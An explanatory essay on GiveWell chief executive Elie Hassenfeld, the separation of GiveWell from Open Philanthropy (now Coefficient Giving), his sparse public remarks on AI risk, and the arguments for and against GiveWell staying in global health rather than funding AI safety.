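# Elie Hassenfeld on AI Risk and Why GiveWell Keeps to Global Health

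## Who is Elie Hassenfeld, and how did GiveWell and AI-risk funding become separate?

Elie Hassenfeld is the chief executive of GiveWell, a US nonprofit that researches giving opportunities, mostly in global health, and directs donors' money to those it estimates save or improve lives most per dollar. He co-founded it in 2007 with Holden Karnofsky, a colleague at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. GiveWell developed alongside effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Part of that movement has since turned to the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky has too, and he joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025. Hassenfeld has said that advances in AI should worry everyone, himself included, but he has kept GiveWell on global health and poverty.

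For several years GiveWell housed both kinds of work, with one staff and one blog.

### From a hedge fund to a charity evaluator

Hassenfeld studied religion at Columbia University and wrote his thesis on martyrdom in medieval Islam, Judaism and Christianity. Outside class he spent several hours a day studying the Talmud, which he told Ezra Klein (2025), in *What Does It Mean to Give Well?*, mostly taught him how hard it is to know anything. He joined Bridgewater in 2004. Investors there tested their ideas against past prices, but if they kept adjusting a rule until it fitted those prices, it would look excellent and then lose money. Hassenfeld says he applied the same lesson at GiveWell, where he tries to work out what is true before deciding what to do, and to avoid fooling himself.

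In the summer of 2006, Hassenfeld, Karnofsky and a few others agreed to decide where to give a few thousand dollars by the end of the year. Each took a cause, and Hassenfeld's was water in Africa. Charity Navigator, the best-known rating site, then reported little beyond finances, such as the share of spending that went on overhead. Such figures can expose a scam, but a charity may spend every dollar on wells that break down within a year. So he telephoned the charities, which told him that $20 would provide a child with water for life. When he asked how that worked and how they knew, they had no answer and said their million-dollar donors did not ask such things. One organisation accused Karnofsky of spying for a rival because he wanted to know how much it spent in each country. The two men left Bridgewater in the summer of 2007 to run GiveWell full-time. This is a founder's own account,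 given eighteen years later, but the research GiveWell publishes today does read like an attempt to answer the questions he put to those charities.

### How GiveWell prices a life saved

GiveWell (2021) explains, step by step, how it estimates the effect of $4,500 from a grant it directed in 2020 to the Against Malaria Foundation for insecticide-treated bed nets in Guinea. The money buys and delivers 1,001 nets, at about $4.50 each. GiveWell counts only 79% of them, or 795, as in use. At 1.8 people per net, they protect 1,431 people and avert about 1.3 deaths. Adjusting for the effect on other funders lowers the estimate to about one death averted. These inputs are several years old, but GiveWell (2024) uses much the same reasoning in a newer example, where $3,000 of preventive malaria medicine in Nigeria saves about one life.

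Without the nets, about 12 of the 1,431 people protected would die each year from all causes, given Guinea's death rates. Based on academic studies, GiveWell expected the nets to lower that number to about 11.4. That is 0.6 fewer deaths a year, or roughly 1.3 deaths averted over the 2.1 years the nets provide cover. Because this figure is a difference between two death rates, nobody could go to Guinea afterwards and find the person whose life the money saved.

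The final deduction accounts for how funders respond to one another. If one donor pays for nets, others may shift some of their money to different programmes, and GiveWell subtracts the good that their money would have done. This removes almost a quarter of the benefit, and it is the least certain number in the calculation. Charities can report what a net costs and researchers can measure how nets affect mortality, but GiveWell has to judge what another funder would have done. Leaving the step out would be worse, because GiveWell would then credit the donor with nets that someone else was going to buy. Hassenfeld also considers what others will do anyway when he explains why GiveWell leaves some causes alone.

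GiveWell's current figure for nets is $5,500 per life saved, an average over the grants it directed from 2022 to 2024. For its other main programmes, *Our Top Charities* gives $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for seasonal malaria medicine and $4,500 for cash incentives that bring infants in northern Nigeria to be vaccinated. These figures are approximate. GiveWell (2021) rounds them up to the nearest $500 because its models cannot support finer distinctions, and the averages include grants with very different costs per life saved. In March 2024 it made two grants for the same malaria medicine, one at around $3,500 per life saved in the Nigerian state of Borno and one at $6,500 in Togo, where treating a child cost twice as much. GiveWell also expects its costs to rise over time, because it fills the cheapest gaps first.

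Some programmes mainly raise incomes or prevent illness, so GiveWell has to decide how much those benefits are worth relative to averting a death. It calls these values moral weights. In *Q&A with Elie Hassenfeld*, an interview by Nathan Labenz for an effective altruism conference in March 2020, Hassenfeld said that GiveWell had at first used the median of its own staff's opinions, which he called "obviously problematic", and had then paid for a survey of people in the populations it serves. He did not think there were right answers. The weights let GiveWell compare every programme on one scale and fund those that meet a minimum level of cost-effectiveness, or good done per dollar.

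GiveWell directed $427 million in the year to January 2026, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*, and expected the programmes it funded to save about 86,000 lives. For the first time, most of the money (71%) went to water treatment, malnutrition, family planning and other programmes outside the four main ones.

### The arm that would look at anything

This method could only assess charities with trial evidence, data on death rates and a use for more money, and by 2011 GiveWell's founders felt constrained by it. That September, Karnofsky (2011) complained in *Announcing GiveWell Labs* that GiveWell had been ruling out charities outside the areas it had chosen in advance. It had also had to favour organisations that could use almost any sum, because it could not tell them how much its recommendation would bring in. GiveWell Labs would drop both constraints. It would take about a quarter of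 the research time and consider any opportunity in any sector, and donors had committed at least $1 million before anyone knew what it would fund.

GiveWell Labs soon partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2014 the partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project, though it remained part of GiveWell. Its staff looked for causes that were important, neglected and tractable, and accepted that this required many debatable judgments.

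This is how catastrophic risks came to be considered. The most serious are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future potential. They matter enormously to anyone who accepts longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Concern for people alive today can also be reason enough to worry about them. AI is included because it might become what writers on the subject call transformative AI, which would change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. That change could go very well or very badly.

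In 2015, all this was on the GiveWell Blog. GiveWell's *Differential technological development* discussed whether faster progress towards advanced AI would make human extinction more or less likely. Faster progress leaves less time to make the technology safe. But safe and very capable AI might end other dangers, and the sooner it came, the fewer years humanity would be exposed to them.

The post's author compared the two effects using figures from a survey of people at a 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risk. The median respondent put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%, with 5 percentage points of that due to AI. The other 14 points, spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015, come to about 0.16 points a year. If safe AI made the other risks negligible, bringing it forward by a year would remove those 0.16 points. That gain would be cancelled out if the haste raised the risk from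 AI by about 3.3%, from 5% to a little under 5.2%. The author then supposed, for example, that twenty more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI. Each year of haste would then add 0.125 points of AI risk, less than the 0.16 points it removed, so speeding up would be slightly safer.

The author did not recommend acting on this. The author called the net effect unclear, granted that other plausible inputs would reverse it, and had little confidence in the survey's probabilities. The arithmetic is no harder than it is for bed nets, but it relies on guesses from conference attendees instead of trials and death rates. The author suspected that these attendees worried about such things more than most people do.

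A note at the top of the post defined "we" as the Open Philanthropy Project, so the post shouldn't be read as GiveWell's official opinion, still less as Hassenfeld's. The author, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before joining GiveWell, thanked eleven people for comments on a draft, including Karnofsky but not Hassenfeld. Still, the author was a GiveWell employee, and the post appeared under GiveWell's name, alongside the reports on malaria nets.

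### The separation

That arrangement ended on June 1, 2017, when the Open Philanthropy Project became an independent organisation. GiveWell sold it the relevant assets for $2.65 million, and fifteen employees moved across, including Karnofsky. He stepped down as co-executive director, which left Hassenfeld as the sole head of GiveWell. Hassenfeld had no vote on the sale because he was about to join Open Philanthropy's board, and GiveWell left the decision to directors without a conflict of interest.

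Both sides gave much the same reasons for separating. The projects used different criteria and sought different donors, with GiveWell appealing to the general public and Open Philanthropy to a few very rich people. By 2016, most staff worked on only one of the projects. Karnofsky (2017) added in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that GiveWell was known as thorough and fairly uncontroversial, and he did not want his own project's much more debatable work to damage that reputation. He wrote that the two groups would not have chosen to merge if they had first met in 2017.

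Neither announcement mentions AI, and no record of the split suggests that the founders quarrelled over it. The split moved AI risk out of GiveWell along with farm animals, criminal justice and every other cause that GiveWell could not evaluate the way it evaluated bed nets.

Open Philanthropy became one of the largest funders of work on AI risk, and on November 18, 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has supported AI safety since 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion across all causes. Those causes still include global health, so its work overlaps with GiveWell's. It also remains a major backer of GiveWell: it gave $300 million for GiveWell's recommendations from 2023 to 2025, and GiveWell has announced a further $175 million set aside for 2026.

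### Two founders, two paths

Karnofsky eventually left philanthropy to work on AI. He sat on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2017 to 2021, left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, and studied the security risks of AI as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of increasingly powerful models. Amodei is his wife, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Holden Karnofsky* discloses that through her he has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the summary of a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he thinks humanity is handling the arrival of human-level AI about as badly as possible.

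These circles overlapped from early on. Daniela Amodei's brother Dario, now Anthropic's chief executive, explained how he had picked a charity for his 2009 donation in a GiveWell Blog post, *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)* (Amodei, 2010).

Hassenfeld stayed at GiveWell but kept working with Open Philanthropy. At the time of the split he was giving it 10 to 20% of his working time, and GiveWell expected him to continue. His biography in *Q&A with Elie Hassenfeld* says that in 2020 he was helping to set Open Philanthropy's strategy and oversee its work. He still has a formal role as one of four people on the Board of Managers of Coefficient Giving LLC, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. The others are Tuna, Moskovitz and the chief executive, Alexander Berger. That company employs the staff who investigate and recommend grants, including those on AI. There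 is no public record of how the board divides its attention or what Hassenfeld has said about AI in its meetings. But he has helped to govern a major funder of AI safety for more than nine years, so it is unlikely that GiveWell focuses on global health because he has never encountered the case for working on AI.

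## How seriously does Hassenfeld take AI risk?

Most of what Hassenfeld is known to have said about AI risk comes from his answers to two questions, one in 2020 about humanity's long-term future and one in 2024 about AI. Each answer is a few sentences long, and neither includes a number. When asked, he has said he takes AI risk seriously, but any more exact account of his view is guesswork.

### March 2020: the long-term future

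The earlier answer dates from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the effective altruism conference EA Global had just moved online. Gertler, a moderator of the movement's web forum, used *AMA* to collect members' questions until the evening of March 18, when Hassenfeld was due to record his replies. Towards the end of the recording, the interviewer, Nathan Labenz, said the movement had started with much the same concerns as GiveWell and had since taken up a broader set of causes, many of them "more speculative". He asked what Hassenfeld personally thought of that shift and how it had affected GiveWell.

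In *Q&A with Elie Hassenfeld*, Hassenfeld said that the movement worked on causes that were "just so important". He listed humanity's long-term future, animal welfare and building the movement, and called them all "exceptionally valuable". He was happy that other groups worked on them, because that left GiveWell free to focus where he thought it could do the most. He also said it was nice to do his day job and then listen to Toby Ord talk about his new book on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

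He did not mention AI. *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by Ord, a philosopher, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, with AI the largest single contributor at about one in ten. Hassenfeld must have known that AI was part of what people meant by the long-term future. But the phrase also covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and in March 2020 many listeners would have thought of disease first. He praised the intellectual energy going into all this work but did not comment on Ord's estimates.

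His answer commits him to the view that work on the long-term future is very valuable and that it is good that somebody does it, but we can't tell from it how he would rank the causes he listed. One of them, building the movement, is mainly a means to the others. His example of something GiveWell could leave to other people was farm animals. He was talking to effective altruists, he chaired the movement's own fund for global health, and he was helping to oversee Open Philanthropy, which paid for much of the work he was praising. He may well have meant every word, but he was unlikely to say anything less friendly in that setting.

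### 2023: a joke and two evenings with donors

In June 2023 Hassenfeld appeared on the podcast he had mentioned, in an episode titled *Elie Hassenfeld on two big-picture critiques of GiveWell's approach*. The podcast's publisher, 80,000 Hours, gives career advice to people who want to do good and offers listeners a "crash course on transformative AI". AI comes up twice in roughly the last two hours of the conversation, both times in passing.

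When Hassenfeld said that there are no true moral weights, the host, Rob Wiblin, asked in mock surprise whether he couldn't just look them up in the philosophy literature. Hassenfeld said they would have to wait another year, and then he was "fairly confident GPT-7 will have the answer". OpenAI had only just released GPT-4, so this was a joke about philosophers, or possibly about AI enthusiasts, rather than a forecast.

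Later Wiblin brought up GPT-4. He had been reading about malnutrition the week it was released, and it struck him that people could build it and still leave so many children without enough to eat. He said the world is a crazy place. Hassenfeld agreed but didn't give his opinion of GPT-4. He went on to talk about the 500,000 people a year who die of malaria, the lack of clean water, and how much people in rich countries could do to help.

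Wiblin also raised two large objections, that GiveWell should measure people's wellbeing directly and that it should try to speed up economic growth in poor countries, and Hassenfeld replied to both at length. Neither objection was that the same money would do more good by preventing a global catastrophe. That argument would have led him to say much more about AI.

That December, Hassenfeld took questions at two events for GiveWell donors. He appeared in New York with the writer Matthew Yglesias (GiveWell, 2023) and in San Francisco with Neil Buddy Shah, a former GiveWell managing director who by then ran a large global health organisation (GiveWell, 2023). GiveWell published transcripts of both events. The audiences could ask anything, but neither AI nor existential risk came up at either event.

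One question in New York came close to the subject of AI risk. An audience member said people now associated effective altruism with many things that had little to do with GiveWell, and asked how GiveWell made clear to donors that it was not about those things. Hassenfeld got a laugh by asking, "What are you talking about?" He then said that GiveWell was older than the movement and had gained donors and useful criticism from it. About ten years earlier, GiveWell had decided not to call itself an effective altruist organisation, because it did not want to tie its good points to whatever other people did under that name.

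He added that, to the extent that people did connect GiveWell with the movement, they saw it as "the good guys". He didn't entirely accept this, because he thought it made GiveWell's work sound simpler than it was. He had an easy chance to call worrying about AI foolish, in front of an audience that might have enjoyed it, but he didn't. This is weak evidence that he didn't think the worry was foolish, since the question was about branding, but it fits with how he had spoken in 2020.

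### March 2024: "Myself included"

Hassenfeld's clearest statement came in March 2024, when WIRED asked him why so many effective altruists had turned to scenarios about AI. He said that rapid progress "should raise real concerns for everyone. Myself included." He added that he personally can contribute to helping people who are suffering now.

This goes further than anything he said in 2020. He names AI and says he is worried himself, whereas previously he had only praised other people's work. "Should" means he thinks concern is the right response to what is happening, and that people who feel none are missing something. The question was about effective altruists, but by saying "everyone" he treats AI as a concern for other people too.

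He did not say what the concerns were. Rapid progress in AI could put people out of work, help criminals and terrorists, concentrate power in a few companies or governments, or produce systems that nobody can control. WIRED had asked about AI scenarios, so he probably had the more extreme dangers at least partly in mind, but his answer was about the speed of progress and would apply to any of these. Calling the concerns "real" also leaves open how large he thinks the risk is, since someone could say that whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 30%.

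Hassenfeld's remark about people suffering now was about where he can be useful, and it is compatible with thinking that AI is the bigger problem. He had just said that the concerns about AI were real. Out of context, the remark could be mistaken for a mild version of a complaint that critics of effective altruism often make, that talk of future AI disasters distracts from the problems people already have.

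Hassenfeld may have changed his mind between the two dates, since ChatGPT appeared in between and made many people more worried about AI. But Labenz had asked him about the direction of a movement, while WIRED asked about AI, so he might have given WIRED much the same answer in 2020.

### What he has left unsaid

In these remarks, Hassenfeld doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, or say when he expects transformative AI or how hard he thinks alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is. He also takes no position on regulation, on whether companies should slow down, or on whether people worried about AI should go to work at an AI company, as Karnofsky has.

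We can probably infer little from the missing probability, because Hassenfeld is wary of numbers even in his own field. When he told Wiblin that GiveWell thought one hospital programme was 13 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, he immediately called the figure "way too specific" and said they could call it 10 to 15. When someone at the New York event asked for the error bars on such estimates, he said GiveWell didn't know enough to provide them. If he is this cautious about programmes his staff have studied closely, he is unlikely to volunteer a figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe, whether he thinks it is high or low.

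Hassenfeld also gets few questions that would require him to take a position on AI risk. Most people who interview him want to know how to choose a charity. Clearer Thinking's *Why it's so hard to have confidence that charities are doing good* (2022) was meant to cover how GiveWell evaluates charities and weighs different kinds of benefit. In *A conversation with GiveWell's Elie Hassenfeld* (2023), Yglesias talked to him about GiveWell's history, hard questions in global health, and the outlook for its funding. Rational Reminder's *Elie Hassenfeld* is about how data and moral trade-offs can guide giving.

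Hassenfeld and a colleague choose the subjects for GiveWell's own podcast. *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* (March 2026) was about grants GiveWell makes in order to learn something, and another episode, announced that June, was about raising the incomes of people in extreme poverty. He speaks in public often, but usually about subjects other than AI. His answer to WIRED is also more than two and a half years old. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and his view may have changed.

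### Concern, endorsement and ranking

Hassenfeld says AI is worrying, but he spends his working life on malaria and malnutrition, so people on both sides of the argument about AI could claim him as an ally. His concern is consistent with his work, because being concerned about a problem is different from endorsing other people's work on it, and both are different from ranking it above other causes.

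What someone does with their money or career is a poor guide to how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Two people might both put the chance at 5% and be glad that safety research exists, but only one donates to it, because she thinks more research would lower the risk. The other buys bed nets, thinking that safety researchers already have as much money as they can use well. A third person might put the chance at only 0.5% and still fund safety research because he thinks the risk is cheap to reduce.

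Hassenfeld has expressed concern about AI and has endorsed work on the long-term future. He has not said whether a donor with no ties to either cause would do more good by funding AI safety or global health. The closest he has come is saying where GiveWell in particular can do the most good.

He has been more explicit about other problems that GiveWell leaves alone. Asked about climate change at the New York event, he said that GiveWell mostly looks at how it might alter the need for particular programmes. More famine, for instance, could mean more need for nutrition programmes. He said a programme's effect on atmospheric carbon was out of scope, though in a perfect world it would not be. Asked about emergencies such as those in Gaza and Sudan, he said he wished he had a better answer. "We're not trying to select the most important problems," he told the audience, according to GiveWell. He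 said GiveWell was looking for places where donations from people like them would change the most, which he called a very small part of everything that matters. He wasn't talking about AI, but by the same reasoning he could think AI enormously important and still leave it out.

There is also a reason not to read much into the fact that Hassenfeld has never ranked AI safety first. He told Klein that people who run an organisation want it to succeed and find it very hard to look for evidence that it shouldn't receive money. He was talking about the charities GiveWell assesses, but GiveWell has to raise money too. If its chief executive came to believe that donors should fund AI safety instead, he would have strong reasons to keep quiet about it, or to avoid looking into the question too closely. There is no sign that this has happened, but his public statements would probably look much the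 same if it had.

Hassenfeld's seat on the board of Coefficient Giving is better evidence of what he will accept than of what he believes. He may be there mainly for his knowledge of global health, or because he was there at the start. A board member can support the overall strategy without thinking every part of it is the best use of the money, and can be outvoted or persuaded. Still, someone who thought AI safety work was worthless or harmful would find it hard to stay on that board for years, so his seat is decent evidence that he doesn't think so.

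## Why does he think GiveWell should keep to global health?

GiveWell did not start out committed to global health. Hassenfeld told Rational Reminder that he and Karnofsky also studied programmes in New York, where they lived. A charter school there might cost $1,000 to $2,000 per child per year, while a few thousand dollars spent overseas could prevent a young child's death. After a couple of years of such comparisons, they moved their effort overseas because the same money could do more good there. Hassenfeld gives a different sort of reason for leaving the long-term future to other people.

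### The argument in his own words

He has never set the argument out in full, but it is possible to piece it together from things he said in 2020, 2023 and 2025:

1. Humanity's long-term future, animal welfare and building the effective altruism movement are all exceptionally valuable (2020).
2. Other people, donors and organisations already work on them (2020).
3. GiveWell's position, culture and "comparative advantage" suit it to global health, and he doubts it could add much on farm animals, for example (2020).
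4. GiveWell serves donors who want to give "with confidence" and have a big impact (2025).
5. Philosophical judgement is "not part of GiveWell's comparative advantage", so donors should be able to apply their own values (2023).
6. GiveWell can therefore do the most good by staying in global health (2020).

Steps 1, 2, 3 and 6, the core of the argument, come from a single answer in *Q&A with Elie Hassenfeld*. Hassenfeld made the other two points while discussing GiveWell's origins and its moral weights, not as reasons to avoid AI. The 2020 answer doesn't name AI, but it covers the long-term future, so it is fair to apply his reasoning to AI risk.

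Hassenfeld's 2020 answer is about dividing up work. He doesn't say in any of these interviews that he wants to avoid competing with longtermist funders for donors. One of the questions that Gertler collected in 2020 asked what Hassenfeld tells donors who wonder whether their money would do more good for the long-term future. Another asked which ethical and empirical views should lead people to put global health first. The answers would have filled the largest gaps in the argument, but Labenz didn't ask him either question in the recording.

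Step 2 is weaker than it looks. Within global health, Hassenfeld treats a shortage of other funders as a reason to get involved. In 2020 he wanted to look at alcohol policy because alcohol causes so much disease and very few donors prioritise it. In 2023 he told 80,000 Hours that water was the programme that excited him most, partly because it has no equivalent of the big international funds for malaria and vaccines. But outside global health, he treats the presence of other funders as a reason to stay away, without asking whether they have enough money. These positions are consistent only if the other groups are so much better placed than GiveWell that it should leave a cause to them even when it is underfunded, so the argument depends mostly on step 3.

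### What comparative advantage can and cannot settle

Hassenfeld uses "comparative advantage" loosely, to mean something like "what we are especially good at". In economics, an organisation has a comparative advantage in a job if it would give up less other valuable work to do that job than anyone else would. It can be worse than another organisation at everything and still have a comparative advantage in something.

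Here is an invented example. Suppose that in a year GiveWell and a specialist in AI risk could each find one of the following amounts of good giving:

| | Global health | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | 10 units | 5 units |
| Specialist | 12 units | 20 units |

GiveWell is worse than the specialist at both health and AI work, but it has the comparative advantage in health because it gives up 2 units of health for every unit of AI work, while the specialist gives up only 0.6. If GiveWell does health and the specialist does AI, the world gets 10 units of health and 20 of AI work. If they swap, the world gets 2 more units of health but 15 fewer of AI work. Hassenfeld is right that it matters which organization does which work.

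They could also both work on AI, which would produce 25 units of AI work and no health work. That is 5 more units of AI and 10 fewer of health than under the sensible division of labour. If one unit of AI work is worth more than 2 units of health, GiveWell should switch to AI, even though its comparative advantage is in health and it is a mediocre AI funder. If a unit of AI work is worth less than 0.6 units of health, the specialist should move to health. Comparative advantage supports the division of labour only between those two values, and it doesn't show what the true value is.

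The threshold also depends on how many donors would follow GiveWell into AI. If only a fifth of its money followed and the rest did no good elsewhere, GiveWell would produce 1 unit of AI work in place of 10 units of health, and the threshold would rise from 2 to 10. The assumption that the rest would do no good is harsh. If those donors kept giving to health on their own and achieved half as much per dollar, they would still produce 4 units, and the threshold would be 6.

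GiveWell could also keep its health work and offer AI giving only to donors who wanted it. It would then give up 2 units of health for 1 of AI, and the threshold would return to 2. This is roughly what GiveWell did before the Open Philanthropy Project became independent in 2017. But running both would take research time away from health. Hassenfeld said in 2020 that research time was GiveWell's scarcest resource, and that GiveWell spends it where it is most likely to change a funding decision. If the distraction made the remaining health giving 10% worse, the threshold would be 2.8.

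To reach his conclusion, he needs a view about both how much each cause matters and what GiveWell's donors would do. He has said quite a lot about the donors.

### What donors want from GiveWell

Hassenfeld told Rational Reminder that GiveWell's typical donor works in finance in New York or in technology around San Francisco, and expects the kind of evidence and argument they are used to at work. Much of the money comes from people who give a million dollars or more every year. He told 80,000 Hours that a large part of the fundraisers' job is to give these people confidence that GiveWell has done its research well.

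In 2009 or 2010, GiveWell's donors would phone to argue about whether the Against Malaria Foundation monitored its nets closely enough. By 2020, many of them read a little of the research, decided they trusted GiveWell, and left the rest to its staff. GiveWell earned that trust with evidence such as the more than 20 randomised trials of malaria nets, and it could offer nothing comparable for a grant to reduce AI risk. It also has no endowment, and donors who disliked a change of direction could stop giving the next year.

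However, Hassenfeld also said in 2020 that donors want GiveWell to send money wherever it will improve lives most, and that this let it ignore the cause of the day. He was ready to tell them that "boring, everyday malaria control" was a better use of their money than COVID-19, if the research showed that. Donors who would accept that might also accept a surprising conclusion about AI, and many of those in San Francisco must already know a lot about the subject. But they could give to AI safety directly, and some probably do. The share who would follow GiveWell could be well above the fifth in the example, or close to zero.

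The position of GiveWell's largest donor supports Hassenfeld's division of labour better than anything he has said himself. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced in November 2026 that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures had now committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 to 2028, an average of $1.5 billion a year. By comparison, GiveWell raised $616 million from all its donors in its 2025 metrics year (GiveWell, 2026). Coefficient Giving has its own staff to find grants on AI risk, and Reid calls GiveWell's recommendations the "gold standard" for evidence-backed giving in global health. If GiveWell moved into AI, this donor would lose research it relies on in exchange for research it already has.

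The same commitment also makes global health less neglected. Reid accepts that each additional dollar does less good as funding grows, but he expects GiveWell to keep finding far more excellent opportunities than it can fund.

Step 5 of the argument, about donors' values, is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. Hassenfeld would ideally like GiveWell to offer different programmes to donors with different moral views, such as those who care most about reducing suffering. Caring as much about people in the distant future as about people today is also a moral view, and GiveWell's list has nothing designed for donors who hold it. If GiveWell isn't the right organisation to make philosophical judgements, it can't easily tell these donors that global health is the better cause, only that it is the cause GiveWell knows about.

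### The case for putting AI risk first

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, thinks the causes differ by far more than a factor of 2 or 10. He judges a problem by multiplying its scale by how neglected and how solvable it is. He uses this method twice in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*.

He first argues that work on the best global health programmes does about 100 times as much good as typical work on social problems in the US. The world's poorest people are about 20 times poorer than Americans at the poverty line, so a dollar should do about 20 times as much good for them, and choosing the best health programmes perhaps multiplies that by another 5. As a check, he notes that US agencies will spend over $1 million to save a life, while GiveWell has found charities that can do it for about $3,000.

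He then says that work on AI risk is "plausibly another 100 times more impactful again". It receives less than 1% as much investment as global health, and it could prevent harms that include the end of humanity. He estimates that only about 1,000 people research how to align and control AI. He puts global health in his second tier, along with factory farming, climate change and other problems. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* also puts the risks from advanced AI at the top.

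If the factor is 100, Hassenfeld's argument is hard to defend. Even if GiveWell kept only a fifth of its funding after switching to AI, that money would do 20 times as much good as all of its health giving does now, provided GiveWell was as good at AI grants as other funders. It would have to be more than 20 times worse than them for staying in global health to be the better choice. That is possible for an organisation with no experience in the field, but GiveWell could hire people with experience or pass the money to a funder that has it.

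The case for spending on AI safety doesn't depend on caring about future generations. Todd points out that lowering the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point is worth about 80 million lives today. At GiveWell's current $5,500 per life saved with nets, $1 billion saves about 180,000 people. To match that, $1 billion spent on AI safety would need to lower the chance of extinction by only a little over 0.002 percentage points. That is easy to believe, but it is difficult to think of an observation that would show the spending had fallen short.

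The factor of 100 for global health comes from incomes, prices and trials, while the one for AI relies heavily on how little money the field receives. A field can be short of money because few people have found good ways to spend it. Todd grants that progress on AI risk is much harder to recognise than progress in global health, and that experts disagree radically about what to do. He also thinks an amazing opportunity in a second-tier cause is better than a mediocre one in a top cause, and that a great economist shouldn't give up economics to become a biologist. Hassenfeld could quote both remarks in his own defence, but they are advice about individual careers, and a difference in skill has to be very large to outweigh a factor of 100.

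### Berger's reply

Hassenfeld has not answered this argument. Alexander Berger, an early GiveWell employee who now runs Coefficient Giving, addressed it when he made a case for global health in a 2021 interview, *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*. His first point was that donors can save a great many lives, learn as they go, and end up with good reason to think they made a difference.

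Learning from results as you go may be more valuable than it sounds. Berger's main example is the campaign to get hens out of cages, where funding grew more than tenfold after the first victories showed that the tactic worked. Feedback also exposes failures. GiveWell once recommended a programme that paid poor farmers in Bangladesh to look for work in the cities between harvests, because trials with one or two thousand people had gone well. But in another trial, at the scale of 100,000 people, the payments produced no extra migration, and the programme closed. A funder trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened may wait decades for such feedback, or never get it.

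Berger also said that Open Philanthropy's longtermist team was spending well below its budget because it did not know where to put the money. If so, the field's neglect was a poor guide to what an extra dollar could do, because that dollar would have gone unspent. He thought that many longtermist proposals were either rather bland or hard to defend as reliably good. He did not claim that helping people sooner is better in itself, and he acknowledged that global health work also has uncertain effects on the distant future. Saving a neighbour's life 10,000 years ago, for example, might have mattered mostly through its effect on later history, which nobody could have foreseen.

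This reply is better than Hassenfeld's because it bears on how much good each cause can do. Parts of it are now out of date. Todd now points to many concrete research projects in AI safety that seem likely to help at least a little. In September 2026 Berger told Ben Smith, in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that what his colleagues had predicted many years ago was now happening. His point about feedback still holds, because people can predict a danger correctly without knowing how to reduce it, but the danger is harder to dismiss as speculation than it was in 2021. Even in 2021, Berger did not conclude that everyone should choose global health. He helped to run an organisation that funded both causes, and he called practical safety work on existing AI systems "awesome".

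### Does GiveWell just prefer what it can measure?

A sceptic might say that the argument about skills and feedback hides a bias, and that GiveWell learned to measure health programmes and now thinks the best causes are the ones it can measure. Hassenfeld partly agrees about the history. He said in 2020 that he and Karnofsky knew nothing about charity or international development when they began, so they went where data was easiest to find.

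He also said that GiveWell was already supporting work that is much harder to quantify, and was exploring laws on lead paint, tobacco and alcohol, where nobody can run a neat trial. He complained that people still thought it would consider only short-term programmes with randomised evidence. This is a fair answer to the charge that GiveWell insists on trials, but it is less relevant to AI, because people can eventually count the effects of a law on lead paint.

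His comments on subjective wellbeing (how people rate their own lives) show how he handles weak evidence. The Happier Lives Institute, a smaller charity evaluator, wanted GiveWell to measure everything by wellbeing, and recommended StrongMinds, which runs group therapy for women with depression in Uganda. Hassenfeld accepted that wellbeing matters and that GiveWell's moral weights were an immature part of its work. But he worried that women who had been through the therapy might tell researchers what they wanted to hear, so GiveWell cut the measured effect by 20%, though he admitted he had very little idea whether that figure was right. GiveWell took off another 25% because large programmes rarely run as well as small trials, leaving 60% of the measured effect. He guessed that StrongMinds did one to two times as much good per dollar as giving people cash, which was too little for GiveWell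 to recommend it.

So GiveWell discounts weak evidence rather than ignoring it. In one part of its analysis of deworming pills, it counts only a tenth of the measured effect, yet it has still funded deworming. The same discount would reduce Todd's factor of 100 to 10, which would still put AI risk well ahead of global health. To rank AI risk lower, Hassenfeld would have to think that the original factor was wrong or that AI grants could easily do harm.

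Hassenfeld's answer on economic growth is the best guide to what he might say about AI risk. Critics had argued that growth does far more for poor countries than health programmes, so donors should fund work on economic policy. Hassenfeld gave 80,000 Hours three objections: experts disagree about which policies to push, the World Bank and many others already work on the problem, and bad advice could do real damage. All three apply to AI risk at least as well, although far fewer people work on it.

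Wiblin then read him a calculation from the critics. By their figures, all the world's economists cost about $6 billion, and China's faster growth after 1977 was worth $14 trillion. If the profession had achieved nothing in 50 years except making that growth 4 percentage points more likely, it would still have done more economic good than the anti-poverty programme they compared it with. Like the argument for AI safety, this calculation multiplies a small change in probability by an enormous stake. Hassenfeld replied that one could say something similar about basic medical discoveries, and that he did not know how to use the comparison to decide what to fund next. He had "absolutely no idea" whom to pay to raise growth in a given country.

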